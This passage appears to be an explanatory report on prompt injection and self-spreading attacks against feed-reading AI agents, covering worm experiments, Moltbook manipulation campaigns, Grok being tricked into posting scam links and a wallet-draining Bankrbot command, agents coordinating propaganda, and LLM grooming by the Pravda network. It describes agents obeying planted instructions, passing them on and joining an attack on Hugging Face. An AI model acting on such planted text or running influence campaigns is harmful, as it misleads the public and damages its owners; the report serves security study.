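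In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, and put one altered picture in the memory of a single agent. The picture spread exponentially until it had reached almost all of them. *Cowpox* (2025), a paper on defending against this attack, explains that the alteration made an agent's memory search more likely to select the picture for the next chat, and made the model produce the harmful output that helped pass the picture on. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) adds that the attack exploits the agents' shared visual encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers. The simulation therefore combined the two conditions that favour the attacker most, a uniform population and a picture that agents pass on unchanged.

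Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that text can also copy itself between agents working together in one system. These agents routinely act on each other's messages, while the hydrologist's agent has less reason to obey a stranger's post.

### Experiments with OpenClaw agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading messages on unmodified OpenClaw agents. The agents ran on one isolated machine and communicated through a simulated chat channel. A trial succeeded only if the victim agent wrote the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, carried them out after a restart, and passed them on in response to an ordinary message.

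The instructions reached the victim through a link to a web page, a recommendation to install a malicious skill, or the text of the message itself. The researchers tested each route with three harmful actions and five models, running 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. It worked most often through the malicious skill (82%), followed by the message text (55%) and the link (51%). Among the models, it worked least often against Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (40%) and most often against MiniMax M2.5 (84%).

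The researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five steps from one agent to the next. On average, the chains lasted 4.8 steps with the skill, 4.1 with the link and 3.0 with the message. Agents had to write the message out again at each step, and its wording became weaker, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer. The skill and the web page stayed the same, as a repost would, because the platform copies the post exactly. These chains seem to have used MiniMax M2.5, the study's default model, and would probably have been shorter with other models.

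Some agents passed the instructions on without carrying out the harmful action. Kimi K2.5 carried it out in 48% of trials but passed the instructions on in 55%. An agent can therefore spread the attack even if its owner sees no damage on her own computer. The researchers also adapted the attack to Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax M2.5.

### From chat channels to feeds

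Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimate growth with the same formula as above. They assume that each agent meets five others per cycle, which gives an R of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi. If owners clean 5% of the infected agents per cycle, their model predicts that about 95% or more of 40,000 agents would be infected in the long run. If owners clean half, it predicts 37% to 58%. If each agent meets only one other per cycle and the success rate is average, cleaning half stops the spread in the model.

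The number of contacts is an assumption, and the success rates come from a setting that helps the attacker. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each victim, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. The first attempt succeeded in 46% of cases on average. An agent reading a feed usually reads a post once, with no conversation. The researchers expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages surround the malicious one and people may notice it.

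The table shows how many agents would have to read each repost for R to reach 1 at various success rates. The first three rates come from the tests of planted instructions described earlier.

| Test | Success rate | Readers needed per repost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single attempts | 0.2% | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | 0.5% | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public competition | 8.5% | 12 |
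| Kimi K2.5, *AgentWorm* | 40% | 2.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, *AgentWorm* | 84% | 1.2 |

These rates don't measure reposts, which agents may make more readily than they take harmful actions. In the Weibo simulation, reposts made up between 1.6% and 5.5% of agents' actions when the prompt described reposting as usual. If the same share of readers reposted a given post, each copy would need 18 to 63 readers to produce one repost on average. At such rates, an ordinary popular post can also spread from agent to agent, and an attacker might do better with a post that agents readily repost than with one that gives them instructions.

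### Which messages agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* supports the idea that harmless-looking messages spread more easily. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent, whose system prompt promoted an idea, could only send messages to the others. To find effective prompts, the researchers had a language model vary them over several generations and scored each version by how well it spread.

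The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for whales also spread among Haiku agents, which started a whale project and recorded it in their memory files. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the message on. This is a problem for any self-spreading post, which must survive many such steps. A short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all the spread. *Mind Viruses* concludes that the risk is real but limited for now.

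Agents are more likely to do harmful work when it seems already under way. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks that could involve a forbidden action. On the normal versions, the four model setups carried out the action in 0% to 5% of cases. When the researchers put part of another agent's harmful work in the context and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful result.

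This could help an attack spread even if agents rarely start one themselves. But the study presented the harmful work as the agent's own earlier steps, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's post. It also tested only one handover at a time and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, did not demonstrate a chain of handovers.

### Outside the laboratory

OpenAI has found self-copying instructions with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one example that made an agent append an entire incoming email, including its hidden instructions, to its reply. Others made agents copy the instructions into files, code comments or Slack messages. None of the published examples shows a second agent acting on a copy, and OpenAI observed no effects outside its simulated tools.

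Håkon Måløy, a security researcher, got Microsoft's Copilot, a commercial product, to read invisible text in a Word document and copy it into a new one, according to *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026). Anyone who used the new document as a source could trigger the copying again. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, and after two failed fixes Måløy published his findings without the text of the attack. The attack depends on people choosing documents to reuse, so it would probably spread more slowly than a post that agents read every half hour.

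The closest case involving posts occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board during a security test. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Nobody had planted a self-copying post on the board. Messages there may have drawn more agents in, but Wu and colleagues point out that agents with similar tasks could also have found the board independently.

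As of early October 2026, no published report appears to confirm a self-spreading post on a live social network. Bursts of near-identical posts on Moltbook don't prove that a post spread itself, because one operator with many accounts can also produce them. To confirm it, researchers would need records showing that each agent read a copy before posting its own.

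## What has happened on live networks?

Researchers can collect public posts from a live network, but usually only an agent's owner and the platform can find out what the agent read before it acted. There is therefore plenty of evidence that people published manipulative posts, less that agents read them, and very little that agents then did what the attacker wanted. Most measurements come from Moltbook's first weeks, and the clearest harmful actions took place on X.

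### Manipulative posts on Moltbook

Within days of Moltbook's launch, people began writing posts that asked agents for upvotes. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) analysed 19,802 posts from January 28 to 31 and found 506 (2.6%) with embedded instructions for AI readers. One account published 60 nearly identical posts, each with a hidden request to upvote the post and follow another account.

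Two later studies covered more material. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched a longer run of the Simula data for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to sort posts into four classes.

| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, January 28–31 | 2.6% injections |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, January 28–February 5 | 3.3% attacks |
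| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, January 28–February 13 | 12.88% manipulative, 1.48% malicious, 3.7% toxic |

The 12.88% is the least certain of these figures. 10a Labs' manipulative class includes flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience, so a heated post about machine freedom could count even if its author wanted nothing from the reader. Reviewers checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about this class. 10a Labs warns that the class may be too broad, but gives no error rate. A security expert also reviewed the posts the model had marked as malicious, which can catch false alarms but not malicious posts the model missed.

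These percentages count posts, so one attacker can raise them substantially. On January 31, two accounts, which 10a Labs thinks one person controlled, published 5,295 posts offering upvotes in exchange for upvotes, 4,999 of them in a single minute. The same accounts published another 1,884 posts that imitated a system message and contained fake commands for upvotes and follows. These 7,179 posts equal 17% of everything 10a Labs classified as harmful. One of the two accounts also published the 60 posts in the Simula count. Riegler and Gautam's collection evidently missed most of that campaign, so the studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

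Some attackers aimed for more than upvotes. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that posted a story about an abusive owner and claimed to reveal the key to his cryptocurrency wallet. The account's other threads contained instructions for building a tool to transfer cryptocurrency without confirmation. Zenity Labs did not verify whether any agent complied. The abstract of the Simula report describes manipulation techniques on Moltbook as effective, but Riegler and Gautam counted attempts and did not test whether those attempts changed what agents did.

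### How many agents read the posts

Publishing thousands of posts at once is a poor way to reach agents. According to Zenity Labs, Moltbook instructed agents to fetch the 15 newest posts from their own feed, the 15 newest from the whole site and the top ten on the Hot list. Posts could stay on the Hot list for more than two weeks, so new posts rarely got onto it.

By a rough calculation, the flood of 4,999 posts might have reached only about 60 agents. Suppose 10,000 agents were active, each checked the site every four hours, and each read only the 15 newest posts. About 42 agents would then check in any given minute. Moltbook received nearly 43,000 posts a day at the time, or about 30 a minute, so other posts would have replaced the last of the flood about half a minute after it ended. The flood would have been visible for a minute and a half in total. A single post, visible for half a minute,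 would have reached about 20 agents.

Comments are more direct evidence that agents read the posts. If an agent's comment accurately describes the trick in a post, the post was almost certainly in the model's context, unless a person wrote the comment. Zenity Labs found several such comments, including some explaining that a post was attracting upvotes by claiming from the start to be popular and others warning readers about the wallet attack.

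Zhang, Mei and colleagues automatically classified the replies to attack posts and found that 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% were compliant and 17.0% were philosophical discussion. Most of the rest were neutral. But a reply that agrees to a request doesn't show that the agent carried it out. Exact copies of other comments also made up 51.2% of all comments in the data, and a script could have posted them without reading anything.

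One account ran a better test by hiding an instruction in a post for agents to reply with a particular word and their username. Few would write that reply without reading the hidden text, so each reply would be good evidence that an agent had read the instruction and obeyed it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe the post but do not report how many agents replied this way.

### Zenity's tracked link

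In February 2026, Zenity Labs ran a campaign to test whether agents would act on a post. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the lab's researchers published posts containing a harmless link to their own server, which recorded each visitor's internet address.

The first post was handwritten and resembled a prompt injection. It received five upvotes, a few comments and some visits to its link. A modified version received no upvotes or comments. When the researchers tried to post the original again, Moltbook suspended the account for posting duplicates.

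Zenity Labs then tested drafts on saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts. It replaced one post in each copy with a draft and had its own agents, which ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet and Opus models, read the copies. The agents mostly ignored simple injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed hard for engagement. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. The agents responded more to stories about an investigation, posts that ended with an open question, and discussions of agents' own settings. This fits the earlier finding that commands have inconsistent effects on what models choose. But Zenity Labs published no numbers for these tests, so it is unclear how much better these posts worked.

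For the live campaign, the researchers registered several accounts and generated varied posts about a proposed network for coordinating agents. Their accounts upvoted one another's posts. In less than a week, the server recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

Zenity Labs treats each address as one agent, but does not explain how it distinguished agents from other visitors. People can click on links on Moltbook, and search engines and researchers run programs that follow links automatically. Several agents can also share an address, and one agent can use several. Zenity reports over 1,000 agents in its summary and results, but "hundreds" in its conclusion.

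The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. The total of 1,000 is 0.07% of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts but about 10% of the 10,037 agents active in the busiest 24 hours that Zhang, Mei and colleagues recorded. Zenity Labs doesn't state how many posts it published, and its estimates of how long a new post stayed visible range from under a minute to ten minutes.

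It is also unclear whether the agents' owners would have objected, since an agent meant to browse a forum may reasonably open a link in an interesting post. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same method to deliver something harmful. The linked page could have contained planted instructions, but the campaign did not test whether agents would follow them.

Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits when people worry about those agents. But it also concludes in the same article that Moltbook was much smaller than its publicity suggested, and acknowledges on its website that the amount of genuinely autonomous activity is still unknown.

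### How autonomous were the accounts?

Comments and upvotes on Moltbook are poor evidence of how agents respond to manipulation if people or simple scripts operated most of the accounts. Li tried to identify the autonomous accounts by the timing of their posts. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the average interval. An account that posts exactly every four hours has a ratio of 0, while one that posts in irregular bursts has a ratio above 1.

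Li calculated this ratio for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. He classified the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced, and left the remaining 29.9% unclassified. Most of the 55,932 accounts in his data had too few posts to include.

The method probably underestimates the number of autonomous agents. An agent can visit at regular intervals without posting each time. If it posts at random on a share *q* of its visits, its ratio is

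√(1 − *q*).

An agent that posts on half its visits therefore has a ratio of 0.71, which Li leaves unclassified. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

Interruptions raise the ratio further. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study period. An agent with 20 intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours has a ratio of about 1.4, so this otherwise regular agent would count as human-influenced if the calculation included the shutdown. The method can also miss human influence, because a person can schedule prewritten posts at regular intervals.

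Li used the shutdown to check his classification. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours did so at irregular intervals. Li concludes that human-operated accounts returned first. But elsewhere he writes that autonomous agents returned first because they needed no manual work, and reports that 47.9% of accounts active from February 3 to 6 posted at regular intervals. Both percentages could be correct because they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other.

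Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and they infer that people ran most agents interactively. But agents that choose their own actions could produce the same pattern if they run on laptops, since an agent stops when its owner closes the laptop for the night.

Li also cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The number of registered accounts is therefore nearly useless for estimating how many independent agents could read a post. The finding doesn't show that people controlled what each agent did, since someone can register 88 agents and let them all run unattended.

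None of this rules out manipulation. If an owner tells an agent what to post but leaves its timer on, the agent still reads strangers' posts between those instructions and may act on them. Even an account with very irregular posting times could be vulnerable. But a script without a language model can't be manipulated this way, so its comments and upvotes don't belong in the evidence. Comments and upvotes from people posing as agents, as a researcher did for Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, don't belong there either.

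In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler explains that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way. An agent that reads an attacker's post still faces the same risk whether a person or another agent wrote it.

### Grok and links hidden in advertisements

A chatbot's public replies on X are better evidence because anyone can compare them with the posts it was answering. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers users who tag its account there. In September 2025, the security company Guardio reported that scammers were using Grok to get around X's advertising rules, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025).

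X does not allow links in the text of promoted posts. Scammers advertised videos with sexual content and put a link in the small field below the video that names its source. X apparently didn't scan this field. They then replied to their own advertisement, tagged Grok and asked where the video came from. Grok read the field and answered with a clickable link. Some of the links led to fake security checks and to software that steals personal information.

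Grok's answers contained the hidden link, which is strong evidence that Grok read the link and acted on it. Guardio found hundreds of accounts using the method over several days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. Guardio did not report how often Grok answered or how many people clicked. Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links* quotes a Guardio researcher's estimate that the advertisements received between 100,000 and more than 5 million views, but the estimate doesn't show how many people saw Grok's replies.

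The scammers asked Grok an ordinary question and it answered correctly, so they needed no hidden instruction. Grok's replies still fit the definition of manipulation used here, because X is unlikely to want its chatbot to publish links that its advertising rules prohibit.

### Grok and the Bankr trading bot

Bankr is a cryptocurrency service on X. It creates a wallet for each account that interacts with it, and its bot, Bankrbot, carries out financial commands that users write in public posts. Because Grok also posts publicly, a user could try to get it to write something Bankrbot would treat as a command.

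On March 7, 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new digital token that would be created through Bankr, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB). The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that Grok's interactions led to 17 tokens and that DRB reached a market value of more than $30 million. Bankr's developers then stopped their bot from responding to Grok.

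Accounts differ on how much of this Grok did. Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) says the user, not Grok, created DRB through Bankr. Another ForkLog article quotes Grok's post, which recommends the name and ticker but contains no obvious command. The first token may therefore have been what the user wanted, with Grok providing only the name. But the developers blocked Grok, which shows that they didn't want this to continue.

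A year later, around May 4, 2026, someone used the same connection to take money. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. Grok's wallet held a digital membership token that apparently gave it more power to transfer funds. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the token as a gift and part of the attack. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok. Grok replied with a plain English translation, which was a public instruction to Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker, and Bankrbot sent them.

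Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, said that 80% had been returned and that the rest was still under discussion. He also said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had blocked Grok's replies, but that the developers left the block out when they rewrote the software.

The transfer is well documented, because Bankrbot announced it and it appears on the blockchain, the public record of transactions. The wording of the attack is less certain, because the attacker's post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it, and the description relies on what other people wrote. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) and an entry in the AI Incident Database also list the case, but they summarise reports of it and don't independently confirm it.

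Grok could have caused this loss without knowingly agreeing to a payment. Translating Morse code is a normal request, and Bankrbot was designed to accept commands from the account that controlled a wallet. The attacker had Grok post the command because Bankrbot gave Grok's posts more authority than a stranger's. If the hydrologist's account controlled such a wallet, a reply from her agent could also trigger a payment, even if the agent had no payment tool.

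Grok and Bankrbot respond when someone addresses them, so these cases don't show how often a personal agent that checks its owner's feed on a timer would act on a post it finds there.

### Likes and reposts

Moltbook displays each post's upvote count, but these counts are unreliable evidence of what agents liked. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that attack posts scored on average six times as high as ordinary posts (309.3 against 51.3). They conclude that social engineering, such as philosophical appeals to break free of human control, is more effective than technical attacks.

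A few posts account for much of this difference. The researchers classified the four highest-scoring posts on the site as social engineering, and these had a combined score of about 2.8 million. Even if all 15,915 attacks in the data were posts, their combined score would be about 4.9 million, so these four make up more than half of it. Three of the four came from accounts that Li identified as part of a bot farm.

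Other evidence also points to false votes. A widely discussed post described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once. One manifesto had 65,306 upvotes in Riegler and Gautam's data but a score of only 190 in the later study. The high scores may therefore reflect people exploiting the voting system more than agents responding to the posts.

Vote counts can also understate how popular a post was with agents. Zenity Labs found that a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first, so an agent that doesn't remember its earlier visit could upvote the same post twice and leave no vote.

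The most specific evidence on attracting upvotes comes from Zenity Labs' campaign on Moltbook. One of its posts received 35 upvotes, 14 from Zenity Labs' own accounts. The other 21 could have come from agents, scripts or people operating accounts. That count is not unusual for Moltbook, where Li found an average of 38.16 upvotes for posts that followed the site's suggested topics and 7.74 for other posts. Zenity Labs did not publish a comparable post without the features it expected to attract agents, so there is no way to tell how many of the 21 upvotes were due to those features.

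The evidence for reposts is similar. Zenity Labs found that other accounts had published variations of its posts, and it links to three examples. Some agents may have copied the posts after reading them, but their owners could also have told them to. Similar posts from different accounts are also not unusual on Moltbook. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or activity at the same times, in 13.7% of accounts.

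No published field study appears to have measured how much a manipulative cue increases agents' likes or reposts compared with the same post without it. The main documented cases of unwanted action outside the laboratory are Grok's replies with harmful links and the transfer from its wallet. Hundreds of agents probably visited Zenity's link, but it is unclear whether their owners would have minded. Unwanted likes could be common and go unnoticed, because an owner who asked for likes has little reason to check each one, and on X a like from the hydrologist's agent looks the same as one from her.

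## How far does this resemble an influence operation?

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually disguised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, such as a government using fake accounts to sway voters in another country. Such operations have long depended on the apparent approval of other people, and anyone who manipulates the hydrologist's agent into liking a post gains hers.

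### How an influence operation works

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, divide online operations into ten phases, based on cases that Meta's investigators regularly handle. The operators acquire accounts and other assets, disguise them, gather information, coordinate, test the platform's defences and evade detection. They publish material, either indiscriminately or for a particular audience. They may also take over other people's accounts, and they try to keep operating after a platform removes them. Few operations go through every phase. Nimmo and Hutchins call the sequence a kill chain because a defender who stops one phase can disrupt at least part of the operation.

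Other frameworks divide an influence operation into different phases. DISARM, which many analysts use to describe disinformation campaigns, has four: plan, prepare, execute and assess. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, has ten, including "laundering" and "amplification".

Five steps matter most for feed-reading agents. Suppose a mining company wants residents to believe that a new mine won't affect their wells. The table shows what the company might do and where an agent could become involved.

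| Step | What the company does | Where an agent can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Create accounts | Opens 20 accounts that look like local farmers and engineers | Not needed |
| Seed the message | Posts from one account that the mine poses no risk to groundwater | The hydrologist's agent reads the post |
| Fake agreement | Adds likes and approving comments from the other accounts | Her agent likes the post too |
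| Get genuine users to repeat it | Encourages real people to share the post | Her agent reposts it under her name |
| Reach the audience | Waits for residents to see it | Residents see a hydrologist's apparent approval, or ask their own agents, which have read the post |

The hydrologist's agent is a target when it reads the post, an unwitting amplifier when it reposts it, and a source of false evidence when residents mistake the agent's like for her own judgement. The agent can play all three roles in a single run.

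People, too, have unknowingly helped influence operations spread their content. In 2020, Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts for propaganda, recruited freelance writers for a website called PeaceData. According to Nimmo and Hutchins, one of its methods was to ask contributors who didn't know about the operation to share its articles with their own networks. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes a similar sequence in which Russian accounts first faked attention for a story and real users then liked and shared it. But the PeaceData writers knew what they had shared, whereas the hydrologist may never see the repost.

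Sometimes the agent's owner is the intended audience. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites Microsoft researchers who documented "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which planted instructions are meant to make an assistant keep recommending a particular company. The owner would then hear the recommendation from their own assistant instead of from the company.

### What the two have in common

Influence operations use many of the same cues on people. In the heartbeat experiment, unanimous comments made a false claim more convincing to agents, and operators use groups of fake accounts to give people the same impression of agreement. A famous affiliation changed which papers models chose, and false authority also works on people. Russian military intelligence invented a journalist called Alice Donovan and submitted articles in her name to news sites, at least one of which published them.

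Repetition also works on both people and models, at least to some extent. Operators repeat slogans and hashtags to make a view seem common, and models abandoned correct answers more often when four peers disagreed with them than when one did.

Operators also hide where a message comes from. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and published hacked material on a site called DCLeaks, which it described as part of WikiLeaks. When an AI agent saves a note about a message, the note may leave out the origin even if the attacker did nothing to hide it.

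### What is different about agents

The mining company needs to change what some residents think or say, but an attacker who wants a like from an agent only needs the model to output one tool call. The agents in *The Like Trap* had no memory between rounds, so they could not have formed a lasting opinion about the posts they liked. People can also act without changing their opinions, for example by clicking a link in a fake email. Some attacks on agents are closer to hacking or scams than to propaganda, and Nimmo and Hutchins designed their framework to cover all three.

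A second difference is that many agents may run the same model, so the same wording may work on a large share of them, whereas human audiences are more varied. Each agent's instructions and earlier posts can still change how it responds.

Agents also read posts more reliably than people do. Spamouflage, a Chinese network that posted videos on several platforms, typically received no engagement from accounts outside the operation. Its posts often lacked hashtags or mentions that could attract an audience, and people had little reason to look for them. An agent that fetches ten posts has all ten in its context, however dull, and may fetch more every half hour.

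Finally, attackers can test their posts privately and cheaply. Influence operators also run tests, for example by posting variations of a banned message to see which the platform detects. But the platform can notice these tests and remove the accounts. An attacker targeting agents can test drafts on the model instead, as Zenity Labs did, so the platform sees only the posts that passed and loses an early chance to detect the attack. The model's developer might notice the tests if the attacker uses its service, but not if the attacker runs an open model on their own computer.

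### When agents run the operation

Agents can also be the operators of an influence campaign, doing what the person running it wants without having been manipulated. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, simulated such a campaign on an imitation of X. Ten agents were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles derived from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election. Half of the 40 shared the campaign's views and half opposed them. All 50 agents ran Llama 3.3 70B.

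The researchers compared three conditions, with three 50-round runs of each. In the first, operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also received performance figures every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that were of other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
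| Overlap in what pairs of operators reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The shared goal seems to explain most of the operators' support for one another. Operators who knew only the goal directed 82% of their reposts to teammates. If they had chosen accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%, since each operator had nine teammates among 49 other agents. They probably favoured teammates because those were the accounts promoting the candidate and the hashtag. Orlando and colleagues instead emphasise that knowing the teammates had nearly as much effect as planning together.

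The word "emergent" in the title should also be read with some caution. According to the main text, operators received no explicit coordination guidelines, but according to the appendix, the prompt that named their teammates included explicit instructions for coordination. Some of the increase from 82% to 96% may therefore come from those instructions.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results, but it gives no figures for the larger version. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says such campaigns are already technically possible, but notes that the study was only a simulation. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* simulated 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones and found that groups without a leader did more damage than groups with one.

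### Do the simulated users tell us about real agents?

The 40 ordinary users in the USC simulation were all language models reading a feed, so in one respect they are better evidence about agents than about people. Over 80% of those whose views matched the campaign had adopted the hashtag after seeing only ten of the operators' posts, while those with opposing views took longer. The hydrologist's agent might also repost a message more readily if it fits her profile.

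But the simulation can't show how often her agent would repost campaign material. A random draw determined whether the simulated agents took actions such as liking or reposting, and the model wrote the content. The agents also played voters with political opinions, whereas a deployed agent follows its owner's instructions. And the study didn't compare posts with and without a given cue, so it doesn't show what made an ordinary user repost something.

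The study's evidence about what operators did is more convincing than its evidence about how their audience responded. Even the evidence about operators is limited, because ten operators can form only 90 directed links among themselves, and they had already formed about 67 when they knew only the goal. That left little room for increases in the other conditions.

### The argument about AI swarms

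Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that AI will remove many of the limits on human-run campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

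The article contains no new experiment and describes the harms as conditional. It argues that a swarm could place the same idea in separate communities, adjust the wording for each, and like its own posts until the idea seemed to have wide support. People might then change their views because they believed others had. Swarms might also run very large numbers of small tests on real users and keep the versions that worked.

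The components of an influence operation exist to varying degrees. Language models have shifted people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and the USC simulation shows that agents can promote one another's posts. But neither result shows that a swarm of agents could infiltrate a real community for months without detection or change how its members vote.

A swarm and a manipulated personal agent also pose different problems for a platform. The attacker owns the swarm's accounts, but has to create them and make them look genuine. The hydrologist's account is genuine, with years of her own posts and colleagues who know her. One repost from it gives the attacker credibility that a new account lacks, but he doesn't control what the agent does next. He can also combine the two methods by using a swarm to fake the agreement that persuades her agent.

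### The Pravda network

Some propagandists appear to target language models through ordinary web pages instead of social media posts. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

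The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". Schroeder and colleagues infer the purpose from the sites' poor design, low human traffic and duplicated articles, which suggest that the main audience is software that collects text. The researchers who coined the term are more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they describe influencing chatbots as the network's "potential" intent.

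Such pages can affect a chatbot if a developer includes them in its training data or if the chatbot finds them through a web search while answering a question. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data, which shows they were concerned about the sites' effect on training but doesn't show that the sites would have changed the model.

Tests of chatbots have produced very different results. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate when they tried 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern. In their results, as quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of responses repeated disinformation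 and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers attribute those references to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. The German broadcaster NDR found chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The British think tank Demos tested 50 claims published by another Russian outlet, which is under European sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of the answers used its content in a way that could spread the propaganda, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

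The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, false claims from the network | About 33% of responses repeated them |
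| Alyukov and colleagues | Four chatbots, 13 prompts | 5% repeated disinformation |
| NDR | 30 queries | 2 cited the network |
| Demos | Five models, 50 claims from another outlet | 16.6% could spread propaganda |
| GDI | Two models, topics with little coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot that finds several reliable articles can reject a false claim, but one that finds only propaganda sites has little else to draw on. GDI's 70% therefore reflects a serious weakness on obscure topics, not the share of everyday answers that contain propaganda. It also doesn't show that publishing millions of articles was necessary, because a few pages might be enough on a topic nobody else covers. And since chatbots can find these sites by searching, the results don't show that the articles influenced any model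 through its training.

A social media feed can have similar gaps. If an attacker writes the only posts about a new modelling program, the hydrologist's agent has nothing in the feed to compare them with. The main difference is that a web page comes up only when someone asks a relevant question, while a post can enter an agent's context without one.

### Would manipulated agents sway people?

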